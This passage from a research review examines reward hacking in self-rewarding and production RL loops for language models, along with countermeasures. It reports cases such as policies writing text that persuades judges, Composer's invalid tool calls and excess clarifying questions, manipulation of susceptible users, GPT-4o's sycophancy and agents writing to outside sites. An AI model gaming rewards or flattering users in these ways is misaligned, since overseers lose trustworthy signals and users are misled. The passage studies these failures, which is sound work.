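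The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the optimal update, and that c and γ stay above zero. For long responses, c will be tiny. If the model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003. Even if every omitted constant were 1, the bound would be uninformative with fewer than about 38,000 samples per round.

The theorem bounds internal consistency but doesn't measure human preference or correctness. In the example with three answers, the model's probability for the first one rises to 98% whether or not it is right. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference". The theorem also doesn't cover Yuan and colleagues' method, in which a written evaluation can favour a response to which the policy assigns a low probability.

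### Rewarding the most common answer

For problems with a definite answer, developers can use majority voting. The policy attempts a problem many times, and every attempt that reaches the most common final answer gets a reward of one. This often works at first because correct attempts reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to be scattered over different answers.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that training on this reward drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer to one, even if that answer is wrong.

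Suppose a policy gives three answers to each of two problems, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The 40% answer is correct for the first problem, and the 35% answer is correct for the second. Assume that the vote always picks the 40% answer, each round reaches the exact optimum with β = 1, and the reference is the previous policy. Each round then multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e, or about 2.7:

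| Round | Average reward | Correct on problem 1 | Correct on problem 2 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 35% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 21% | 43% |
| 2 | 83% | 83% | 10% | 46% |
| 3 | 93% | 93% | 4% | 49% |

Accuracy approaches 50%, which the starting policy would have reached by taking a vote, while the reward approaches 100%. If three quarters of the problems were like the second one, accuracy would instead fall from 36% to 25%.

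In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) observed sharpening on real problems. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial answer, whether it was right or wrong. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one changed from right to wrong.

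Sharpening each problem separately should leave accuracy near that of the initial vote, which for a decent model is well above zero. But one network answers all the problems, and it can also get perfect agreement by giving the same answer to every one, as in Zhang and colleagues' example of a policy that always answers "0".

### When accuracy collapses

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, when they trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 17,000 competition problems. In place of the true answer to each problem, they used the model's most common answer across 32 attempts. At first, accuracy on separate tests roughly doubled, rising as fast as it did in training with the true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, when the model had seen at most slightly more than half of the problems.

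Accuracy then collapsed, while the reward and the KL divergence from the original model suddenly jumped. The model now wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

Shafayat and colleagues also ran a version in which the original model voted once on every problem and the labels never changed. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the best result with changing labels. This is probably because answering "0" to everything earns almost no reward when the labels are fixed. The fixed labels prevent the collapse but still contain all the original model's mistakes.

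The timing and form of the collapse vary. He et al. tuned five rewards based on a model's own confidence or agreement, and performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. With the most stable settings, collapse came at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. Rewarding a response's total probability produced very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding average certainty per token produced repetitive text, because repeated words are easy to predict.

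Harder problems seem to make the collapse happen sooner. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of their problems, those on which the original model's attempts agreed most, accuracy kept improving for three passes through the data. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that performance with majority voting fell sharply after an early peak, particularly on harder questions.

Results also depend on the starting model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), majority voting helped only models already trained heavily on mathematics. A general three-billion-parameter model improved at science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. Another model of that size made no progress until the researchers first trained it on worked solutions with correct final answers. Those solutions had passed an outside check, so part of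 the benefit of a good starting model may come from earlier supervision.

Training is less likely to collapse on a small dataset. When Shafayat and colleagues trained their model on just the 30 problems of a mathematics competition, accuracy levelled off without collapsing, although for nearly every problem the model ended up giving the same answer on every attempt. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another model on the same competition. Agreement among the model's answers quickly reached its maximum, and accuracy stopped improving at about step 125. In both cases the model apparently settled on an answer to each problem before it found a single answer it could give to all of them.

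### When judging is easier than writing

Self-judging has something to teach a policy only if the model can recognise better responses than it usually writes. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define it as:

gap = average quality of the response the model picks from N of its own − average quality of a single response

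They measured the gap for short stories, which have no answer key. A model wrote N stories, compared every pair and picked the one with the most wins. GPT-5.2, an outside judge, preferred the picks to single stories more than half the time, even with N = 2. The advantage grew with N and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

Motwani and colleagues then used the gap for training. A frozen copy of the smaller model compared the policy's stories in pairs on one criterion at a time, and each story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Every 100 steps, the researchers added a new criterion and gave it half the total weight. The policy kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and people preferred its stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons. When the researchers instead trained with a fixed list of criteria and absolute scores, the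 reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the stories did not consistently improve.

This is the best evidence here that self-judging can help with open-ended writing, because people confirmed the result. The judge was fixed, so it could not drift with the policy, and the changing criteria gave the policy less time to exploit any one of them. The method was also given the criteria for a good story, so the model did not have to derive them.

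Models aren't always better at verifying answers than at generating them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that models can check facts better than they can state them only at certain levels of exposure to those facts in training, presumably because a model that has barely seen a fact can do neither and one that has seen it often can do both. The paper also cites tasks where models generate better than they verify. Where models do verify better, training tends to narrow the gap. In the theoretical model proposed by *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025), improvement slows as the gap narrows, which fits the levelling-off in self-rewarding training.

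### Errors that the writer and judge share

A judge can be accurate on average and still mislead the policy, depending on how its errors are distributed. Suppose a judge picks the right answer over a wrong one 80% of the time. If it has an 80% chance of being right on every problem, its mistakes are noise. Taking the majority of five independent verdicts raises its accuracy to 94%, and training should improve the policy on every problem. If the judge is instead always right on four fifths of the problems and always wrong on the rest, extra verdicts don't help, and training makes the policy worse on the remaining fifth.

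A model that judges its own outputs tends to misjudge the same problems it gets wrong. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) examined cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the alternative was right. Models that were better at the task overall were more likely to prefer their own wrong answer. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict made this less common.

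This is the harmful part of self-preference, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over other models'. Strong models may also favour their own answers because those answers are better, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early tests did not separate this explanation from bias. Some judges underrate their own answers. *UDA* (2025) measured self-preference on one set of prompts by comparing each judge with the others, and found values from −38% to +90%, where a negative value means the judge underrated its own answers.

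In self-rewarding training, both responses in a pair come from the same model, so if the judge adds the same bonus to everything the model writes, the bonus cancels out and does no harm. The bias matters if some responses get a larger bonus than others. *UDA* suggests that a judge may favour styles to which it assigns high probability. Self-judging would then reward the model's most typical responses, much like the log-probability reward in Fu and colleagues' theory. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explores response style and fine-tuning data as ways to reduce self-preference in open-ended tasks.

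Even a different model, used as the judge, may make the same errors as the model it judges. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems by asking it, "Is the answer correct?" after each of its solutions. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as high as when the model was trained with the true answers.

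When training continued well past this point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write text that made "Yes" likely, and its solutions became formulaic. Some stated, without giving reasons, that logic allowed no other answer, and others repeated the final answer over and over.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four models, three of them frozen models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy learned phrasing that most of the judges approved. Accuracy also peaked and then declined when some other frozen models each served as the only judge. So the collapse can happen even when the judge is a separate model that doesn't change during training. It resembles ordinary overoptimisation of a flawed reward, and self-judging adds the risk that the reward's flaws match the policy's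 own mistakes.

### A small share of known answers

In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts gave the judge the true answer to some of the problems before asking it whether the policy's answer was correct. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended training when the judge had true answers for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it had them for 1%.

They suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help explain why so few known answers are enough. Suppose persuasive phrasing raises the probability of "Yes" from 95% to 99% on unchecked problems, which adds about 0.04 to the reward. Suppose also that the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.01% when a known answer shows that a response is wrong. The reward is then about −9.2, compared with almost zero for a correct response. If 1% of problems have known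 answers, persuasive wrong responses lose about 0.09 on average across all problems, more than twice the gain. If the reward were the probability itself, the gain would still be about 0.04, but the average loss could not exceed 0.01.

The experiment covers one small model and one kind of problem, so 1% may not be enough elsewhere. Someone must also know the true answers, which is rarely possible for advice or fiction. For some tasks, a mechanical check can replace known answers. He et al. note that running a program or checking a formal proof gives a result that doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so the check doesn't weaken as the model improves.

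The known answers worked, but the policy could not tell which problems had them because they appeared only in the judge's prompt. If it had been able to recognise those problems, it could have solved them properly and persuaded the judge on the rest. Williams and colleagues' chat model learned a similar distinction, behaving well with most users while manipulating the 2% who rewarded manipulation.

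## What has been seen in deployed systems?

Several companies have described training loops that rely on judgements of a released model's outputs or on its users' reactions. These accounts reveal problems that laboratory experiments might miss, but they are weaker evidence about causes because companies usually change several things at once and rarely train a second copy for comparison.

### Reward models that go out of date

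*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, is an early account of iterated reward learning in a released product. Annotators compared pairs of responses in weekly batches, and Meta trained five successive versions of the policy. Before each new version, Meta collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses because it expected the reward model to lose accuracy quickly without them.

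To check for reward hacking, the team also scored the policy with a second reward model, fitted to public datasets. The two reward models had not diverged, and the team suggested that regular updates to the main one might be the reason. This is a guess, because the team did not train a policy against a frozen reward model for comparison. The main reward model had also learned partly from public datasets, so the two could share errors that the check would miss.

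Meta's team trained the third version only on the second version's best-scoring responses and noticed that the new model became worse at writing rhyming poems. They say they solved this by adding top responses from all earlier versions, but they give no figures. This fits the earlier explanation that a training loop loses whatever the latest policy has stopped producing.

A later Meta team measured how quickly a reward model goes out of date. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of a policy that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team repeatedly refitted its reward model to all the comparisons collected so far, then tested old and new reward models on several batches. The table gives the percentage of comparisons on which each reward model agreed with annotators who had judged responses in recorded conversations:

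| Reward model fitted to data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Guessing would score 50%, so the September reward model lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing on a batch dated less than a month later. It did even worse when annotators judged responses during live conversations, agreeing with them on 60.8% of comparisons in its own batch and 50% to 51% in later ones. Adding each new batch to the training data restored accuracy without reducing it on older batches, which the team attributes to keeping the annotators' instructions consistent.

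These figures are good evidence that reward models in production need fresh labels. But we can't tell from them how much of the decline came from changes in the policy, because the product and its users' conversations were changing too.

The team also tested the effect of fresh data in a more controlled experiment. Starting from the same policy, they used reinforcement learning to train one policy on prompts from the latest version's conversations and another on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. They then randomly assigned users to the two policies. Compared with the other policy, the one trained on recent prompts increased engagement breadth, a measure of how regularly people use the product, by 1.6%. It increased engagement depth, a measure of how much active users use it, by 10.6%. Random assignment makes this the best causal evidence from any of these production loops. But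 the experiment varied the prompts, not the reward model's labels, and higher engagement doesn't necessarily mean that users were better off.

### A version that overoptimised

The twelfth version showed the usual signs of overoptimisation. On users' conversations, the reward model scored its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations with internal testers, the figure was 43.7%. Among real users, engagement breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%, whereas the previous version had increased depth by 18.2%.

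The team concluded that training had led the policy to produce outputs that the reward model couldn't score reliably. The user test supports the claim that a higher proxy reward had not produced a better product, but it doesn't show which part of training was responsible. Emoji use rose sharply in this version, but it had also risen in the previous, successful version, so emojis alone are unlikely to explain the result.

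Afterwards, the team aimed to keep reward-model win rates near 60% and below 65%, and treated a large gap between the two kinds of conversation as a warning. Engagement rose again in the next three versions. This is weak evidence for the 65% limit, because the team also changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data, and had based the limit largely on one failure.

Before each release, the team ran the candidate through standard benchmarks, reward-model comparisons, automated safety checks and attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour. They also tracked faults such as unnecessary refusals and stock phrases. They then sent about 10% of traffic to the new version and another 10% to the current one for a week. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch increased both the breadth and depth of engagement. Each test compared a new version only with the current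 one, so a gradual change that harmed users without reducing engagement could pass every time.

An experiment with emojis suggests that a habit can also spread without being rewarded. The team removed every emoji from responses before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team thinks the policy imitates the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Earlier versions of the model wrote many of those turns, so their habits can reach a new version through its prompts. The experiment doesn't rule out that the reward model favoured cheerful wording that tends to come with emojis.

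### Rewards from users' reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs a much faster loop. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company turns users' reactions into rewards for Composer, its coding agent. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the policy being updated.

Training exposed at least two flaws in the reward. One involved the tool calls Composer uses to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so the policy learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success scores +1, a failure scores −1 and the policy would succeed 30% of the time. A valid attempt then scores −0.4 on average, while a discarded example has no effect on training, which is equivalent to a score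 of zero. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The second flaw let the policy avoid a penalty for risky edits to users' code by asking a clarifying question instead, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward kept favouring them, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise that share. In *CharacterFlywheel*, users' ratings created the opposite bias. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, so models that predicted these ratings favoured long answers over questions.

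The evidence about cause is fairly direct in both Cursor cases, because each behaviour exploited a specific rule for calculating rewards and Cursor responded by changing that rule. The flaws were in how the company collected feedback and converted it into rewards, so fresher data would not have removed them. The account doesn't describe a learned reward model that drifted as developers refitted it.

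Rewarding restraint can work. Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. To maximize this reward, the policy should make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, but users accepted a 28% higher share of them. For the same number of requests, that works out to about 1% more accepted suggestions, so the policy had not simply learned to suggest less.

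Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for reward hacking to succeed in Composer, and that each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. This is true only of hacks that someone notices. Feedback usually arrives within an hour of a suggested edit, so code that works at first but fails a month later could still earn a good reward. The experiments on misled evaluators showed a similar weakness in quick checks of programs.

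In a test with users, a newer version's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. This is evidence that the loop improved the measured outcomes despite the two hacks.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

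OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless separately can together make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal scores the honest answer one point above the flattering one, while users' ratings favour the flattering answer by two points. If ratings have 10% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.7 points. If three separate changes each raise that weight by ten percentage points, the honest answer still leads by 0.4 points after any one of them, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 after all three.

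OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without the ratings, and withdrawing the update reversed all the changes at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give the explanation some further support. Drawing on a New York Times investigation involving more than 40 current and former employees, they report that OpenAI's teams examined the update and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

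They also report that the late-March version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged a problem with the last couple of updates. The reward added in April therefore can't be the whole explanation. It's also unclear how new the influence of ratings was, because *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as something the company already used to shape its models.

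Most of OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. The update also did well in tests with a small group of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the updated model's responses and were more likely to return each day. These tests relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so they probably shared the training signal's bias towards answers that please people, and a policy that had learned to exploit that bias would tend to pass them.

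Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, although OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy. The company released the update anyway because the users who tried it liked it. It later called this the wrong decision, added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behaviour problems could block a launch even when user tests look good.

The episode is better described as a bad mixture of reward signals than as a runaway feedback loop. ChatGPT users supplied the ratings, so earlier models' outputs helped shape the new reward. But OpenAI has not reported that ratings of the flattering answers were then used to train a still more flattering model. It withdrew the update within days, so the effect of another round of training is unknown.

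### The creature words

A later episode at OpenAI is closer to a loop. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These metaphors became more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI traced part of the increase to "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose for ChatGPT. It accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language, so the higher rate alone doesn't show that training was the cause.

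More direct evidence came from the rewards. OpenAI compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, whereas a reward with no preference would do so in about half. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the differences, but comparing outputs for the same task rules out the explanation that creatures appeared more often in easier tasks.

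The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI therefore tracked how often creature words appeared during training with and without those instructions, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if a word appeared in 2% of Nerdy responses and 0.02% of ordinary ones, a fivefold increase would take these figures to 10% and 0.1%. The earlier formula for an optimal policy predicts roughly equal proportional increases if the bonus applies to every prompt. The policy seems to have learned to use creature words more often without learning to limit this to the Nerdy personality.

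OpenAI measured both the reward's bias and the parallel increase in creature words. The bias plausibly caused the increase, but this is less certain because OpenAI did not train a comparison model without the Nerdy reward. Something else in training could have increased creature words everywhere.

Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for later training, which can create a feedback loop. OpenAI searched the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 and found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal habits, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. According to OpenAI, the reward made creature words more common in outputs, and fine-tuning on those outputs made them more common still.

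The search shows that the habit had entered the new training data, but not how much difference this made. Measuring that would require fine-tuning two copies of the same model, one on data with the creature words and one on the same data without them. Experiments by Roe and colleagues give some reason to doubt that imitation was the main cause, because imitating a previous model's documents rarely amplified a trait.

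This loop also differs from iterated reward learning. OpenAI doesn't report refitting the biased reward to judgements of the new outputs. The reused outputs served as demonstrations, so training on them could pass the habit on without anyone judging whether creature metaphors were a good idea.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words from its training data. Creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 after Nerdy was retired. But Nerdy had produced two thirds of the mentions of "goblin", so retiring it would have caused a large drop even if the underlying model had not changed.

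GPT-5.5 still had the habit of using creature words because its training began before OpenAI found the cause. It used them more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. The increase may have come from the reused examples, from the biased reward if that was still part of training, or from both. In Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 to avoid such words. This suppresses the habit there without changing the trained model.

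### What companies notice and publish

Companies choose which of these episodes to explain, though outsiders sometimes force them to respond. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that OpenAI's explanation came in the same week that a document it had posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site, revealed the instruction against creature words. In September 2026, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* reported a more serious case. After independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had written to outside websites, the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

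Later that month, OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Because the framework is voluntary, the number of published cases is a poor guide to how often such problems occur, and companies that publish nothing may have just as many.

Published cases also over-represent problems that are easy to see. The word "goblin" is easy to count and odd enough to make people investigate. If a reward model slightly favoured overconfident answers, overconfidence could spread through the same loop, and there would be no distinctive word to search for.

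OpenAI has used AI judges to look for less obvious problems, starting with conversations in which the user's mood seemed to worsen. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the company's rules for model behaviour. Users apparently could not detect some of the problems the judges identified. But starting from worsening moods is a poor way to find behaviour that users enjoy, such as the flattery that helped the GPT-4o update pass its tests.

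## Which countermeasures help, and what do they cost?

OpenAI could filter out creature words once it knew which words to look for. Developers usually don't know in advance which error a policy will exploit, so most countermeasures target a cause of errors rather than a specific error. The policy may have moved to responses that the reward model has little data on, the data may be sparse or noisy, the reward model may be too simple, or the exploit may be one that nobody has judged yet. Each measure below helps with one or two of these problems, but none corrects judges who consistently prefer the wrong thing.

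### Limits on how far the policy moves

KL penalties and early stopping keep the policy near responses that the reward model has data on, but they leave the reward model unchanged. Suppose half of the starting policy's answers are padded and people dislike padding, but the reward model scores padded answers one point higher. If β is the weight on the KL penalty, the optimal policy pads 73% of its answers with β = 1, 62% with β = 2 and 52.5% with β = 10. A stronger penalty brings the rate closer to the original 50%, but never below it.

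The penalty also holds back good changes. Early stopping has a similar drawback, and developers also need to know when to stop. They can't judge this from the proxy reward, which keeps rising, so they need separate evidence, such as human comparisons or a second reward model fitted to different data.

The default KL penalty can be too strong. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and scored its summaries with a gold reward model. Weakening the KL penalty from its default setting improved the gold score. In another run, they kept the original reward model but changed the penalty's reference policy to the latest policy partway through training. The share of summaries that the gold model scored above the dataset's own rose from 59.6% to 67.5%.

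### Pessimism about sparse data

Pessimistic methods allow the policy to move a long way, but only towards responses that the data support. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, look for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the comparisons. For each policy π, they find the reward function R that minimises:

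η × (average R over π's responses − average R over baseline responses − β × KL divergence) + misfit of R to the comparisons

They then choose the policy that maximizes this minimum. The misfit is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty, and η sets the degree of pessimism. Giving a low score to a response that won many comparisons adds a lot to the misfit, but doing so for a response that nobody compared adds nothing, so the method gives that response the lowest score it can.

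Under certain conditions, this reduces to training with DPO plus an imitation loss that raises the probability of the preferred responses. Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with three responses, a, b and c, whose rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The starting policy writes them 45%, 45% and 10% of the time, and the data contain a single comparison, in which a was preferred to b. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy never writes b, however the remaining probability is divided between a and c. A policy that writes c half the time therefore fits the data as well as one that always writes a. The imitation loss resolves this by raising the probability of a.

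The measured gains are small. Liu and colleagues trained two chat models with about seven billion parameters each. In 150 comparisons judged by GPT-4, their method beat plain DPO 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other. Both results are within about 1.5 standard errors of an even split. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for the first model and barely changed for the second. The method needs no extra labels and adds only one setting to tune.

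In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) tested the same combination of DPO and imitation in four set-ups, and it beat plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in only one. They also prove that staying close to the starting policy doesn't prevent reward hacking when the data don't come from that policy. In their example, a bad response appears in about one comparison on average, however large the dataset, and it appears exactly once at least 37% of the time. If its true reward is one point lower than its rival's, it still wins that comparison 27% of the time. So there is at least a 10% chance that DPO learns to favour the bad response, however strong the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

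Sparse data can also make a good response look bad. If an excellent response from the starting policy loses its only comparison by chance, training can suppress it. To prevent this, Rashidinejad and Tian let the labels change during training. Each label starts as the judge's verdict and drifts towards the value at which the policy would stop changing. Pairs that appear often change the policy before their labels drift far. The labels of rare pairs drift before the policy changes much, so it stays close to its starting preferences on those pairs.

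Their full method, POWER-DL, combines these changing labels with an imitation loss and an adjustment for length. It did best when an eight-billion-parameter model learned from about 7,000 comparisons of other models' responses. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 31.5%, compared with 29.6% without the changing labels and 18.5% for DPO. But SimPO, an existing method that adjusts for length without the imitation loss, reached 25.4%, so about half of the gain over DPO may have little to do with pessimism.

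Both papers' guarantees are relative to the best policy that the data cover well, so a pessimistic method may miss better responses that are rare in the data. The guarantees also assume that labels are right on average. If judges consistently prefer flattery, the data will contain many flattering winners, and a pessimistic method will treat flattery as well supported. Liu and colleagues leave iterated training, where the policy's own outputs determine coverage, to future work.

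### Ensembles and shared errors

Some of a reward model's errors depend on arbitrary details of training, such as the random seed. An ensemble consists of several reward models that differ in these details. Developers can average the models' scores, take the lowest one, or subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the average, which penalizes responses whose scores vary more across models. An ensemble of four takes about four times as much compute to train and run as a single reward model. Weight averaging merges the models' parameters into one network, which takes no more compute to run than a single model.

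In the earlier example of picking the best of 1,000 responses with a single reward model, whose errors had a standard deviation of 1, the selected response had an average true value of 2.3. Averaging the scores of four reward models with independent errors halves that standard deviation and raises the value to 2.9. But if half of the error variance is common to all the models, averaging four raises the value only to 2.5, and adding more models cannot raise it above about 2.6.

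Disagreement between ensemble members can't reveal these shared errors. If every member learns from the same comparisons that longer answers win, all of them will overrate padding by similar amounts, and the standard deviation will stay small. Members need different data or different judges, because changing only the seeds doesn't help with this.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, summarise earlier work by Coste, Eisenstein, Ramé and others as showing that ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. They also tested when disagreement between two reward models trained with different seeds indicates low quality, as judged by a gold reward model. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was only −0.05 on the starting policy's ordinary responses, but −0.70 on responses that another policy had learned to write to exploit one of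 the reward models.

Subtracting a penalty for disagreement throughout training may therefore mostly add noise at first and become useful only when the policy starts writing strange responses. Bukharin and colleagues tried plain averaging and subtracting the standard deviation, and neither did better than the adversarial training described below. There is less evidence on weight averaging in repeated training. In Wolf and colleagues' loop, merging small reward models from successive rounds did about as well as using the newest one alone.

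### Refitting without new labels

After the policy has changed, developers can refit the reward model to the old comparisons but give more weight to those that resemble the policy's current outputs. This is importance weighting. If π₁ wrote the responses and πᵢ is the current policy, Ackermann and colleagues give a comparison between responses a and b the weight:

w = (πᵢ(a|x) × πᵢ(b|x)) / (π₁(a|x) × π₁(b|x))

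On average, the weighted error on the old comparisons equals the ordinary error on comparisons of the current policy's responses. Suppose π₁ wrote short, medium and long answers 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, while the current policy writes them 10%, 40% and 50% of the time. People always prefer medium answers and are evenly split between short and long ones. Of 1,000 old comparisons, 420 are between answers of the same length. The rest are as follows:

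| Comparison | Number | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and medium | 400 | 0.2 | 80 |
| Medium and long | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Short and long | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Suppose the reward model can only reward or penalise length. Without weights, the longer answer wins far more often than it loses, so the reward model favours length. With weights, it penalises length, which is the right correction for a policy that now writes too many long answers. This correction needs no new labels, because the 80 comparisons of medium and long answers already contained the evidence for it.

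Even with unweighted data, a more flexible reward model could learn that medium answers are best. Importance weighting therefore helps most when the reward model is too simple to fit all the responses. Weighting can't supply judgements of responses that π₁ never generated, and it repeats any consistent mistake in the old labels.

Large weights also make the result unreliable. If π₁ had written only one long answer in every 1,000, the data would contain about one comparison of a medium and a long answer. That comparison would have a weight of about 400, so it would largely decide how the reward model treats length. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight rose from 1 to 400, keeping the same bound would take 160,000 times as many comparisons.

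Ratios for whole responses can be extremely large, so in the language-model experiments the researchers cap each ratio at 10 by mixing a tenth of the new probability into the denominator, then raise it to the power 0.001. No comparison can then have a weight above 1.0023, and one whose responses have become 10⁴⁰ times less likely still has a weight of about 0.91. The method therefore treats all the comparisons almost equally, and the theory for exact weights no longer applies.

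Ackermann and colleagues refitted the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and reset the reference policy to the latest policy each time. Over three random seeds, the one-billion-parameter summariser's win rate averaged 62.9% with standard training and 73.6% with three rounds of the new method. Three rounds also beat standard training in the five other combinations of model and task, each tested with a single seed. Refitting increased training time by 19%, from 549 to 653 minutes.

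The experiments are better evidence for the whole procedure than for the weights, because much of the improvement probably came from moving the reference. In the single run described earlier, moving the reference alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 68.6% for two rounds of the full method and 71.7% for three. In another set of runs, powers from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no clear trend.

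The method also requires π₁'s probabilities for every response, so developers can't add comparisons of text from an unknown model. The experiments used about 278,000 comparisons, far more than many projects can collect from people.

Reward Learning on Policy (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) uses new samples from the policy but no new human labels. Ackermann and colleagues describe two versions. One improves the reward model's internal representation of the samples, and the other creates artificial comparisons. To create these comparisons, the policy writes ten responses to a prompt, and another model groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group is big enough, the method treats a response from it as better than one from any other group.

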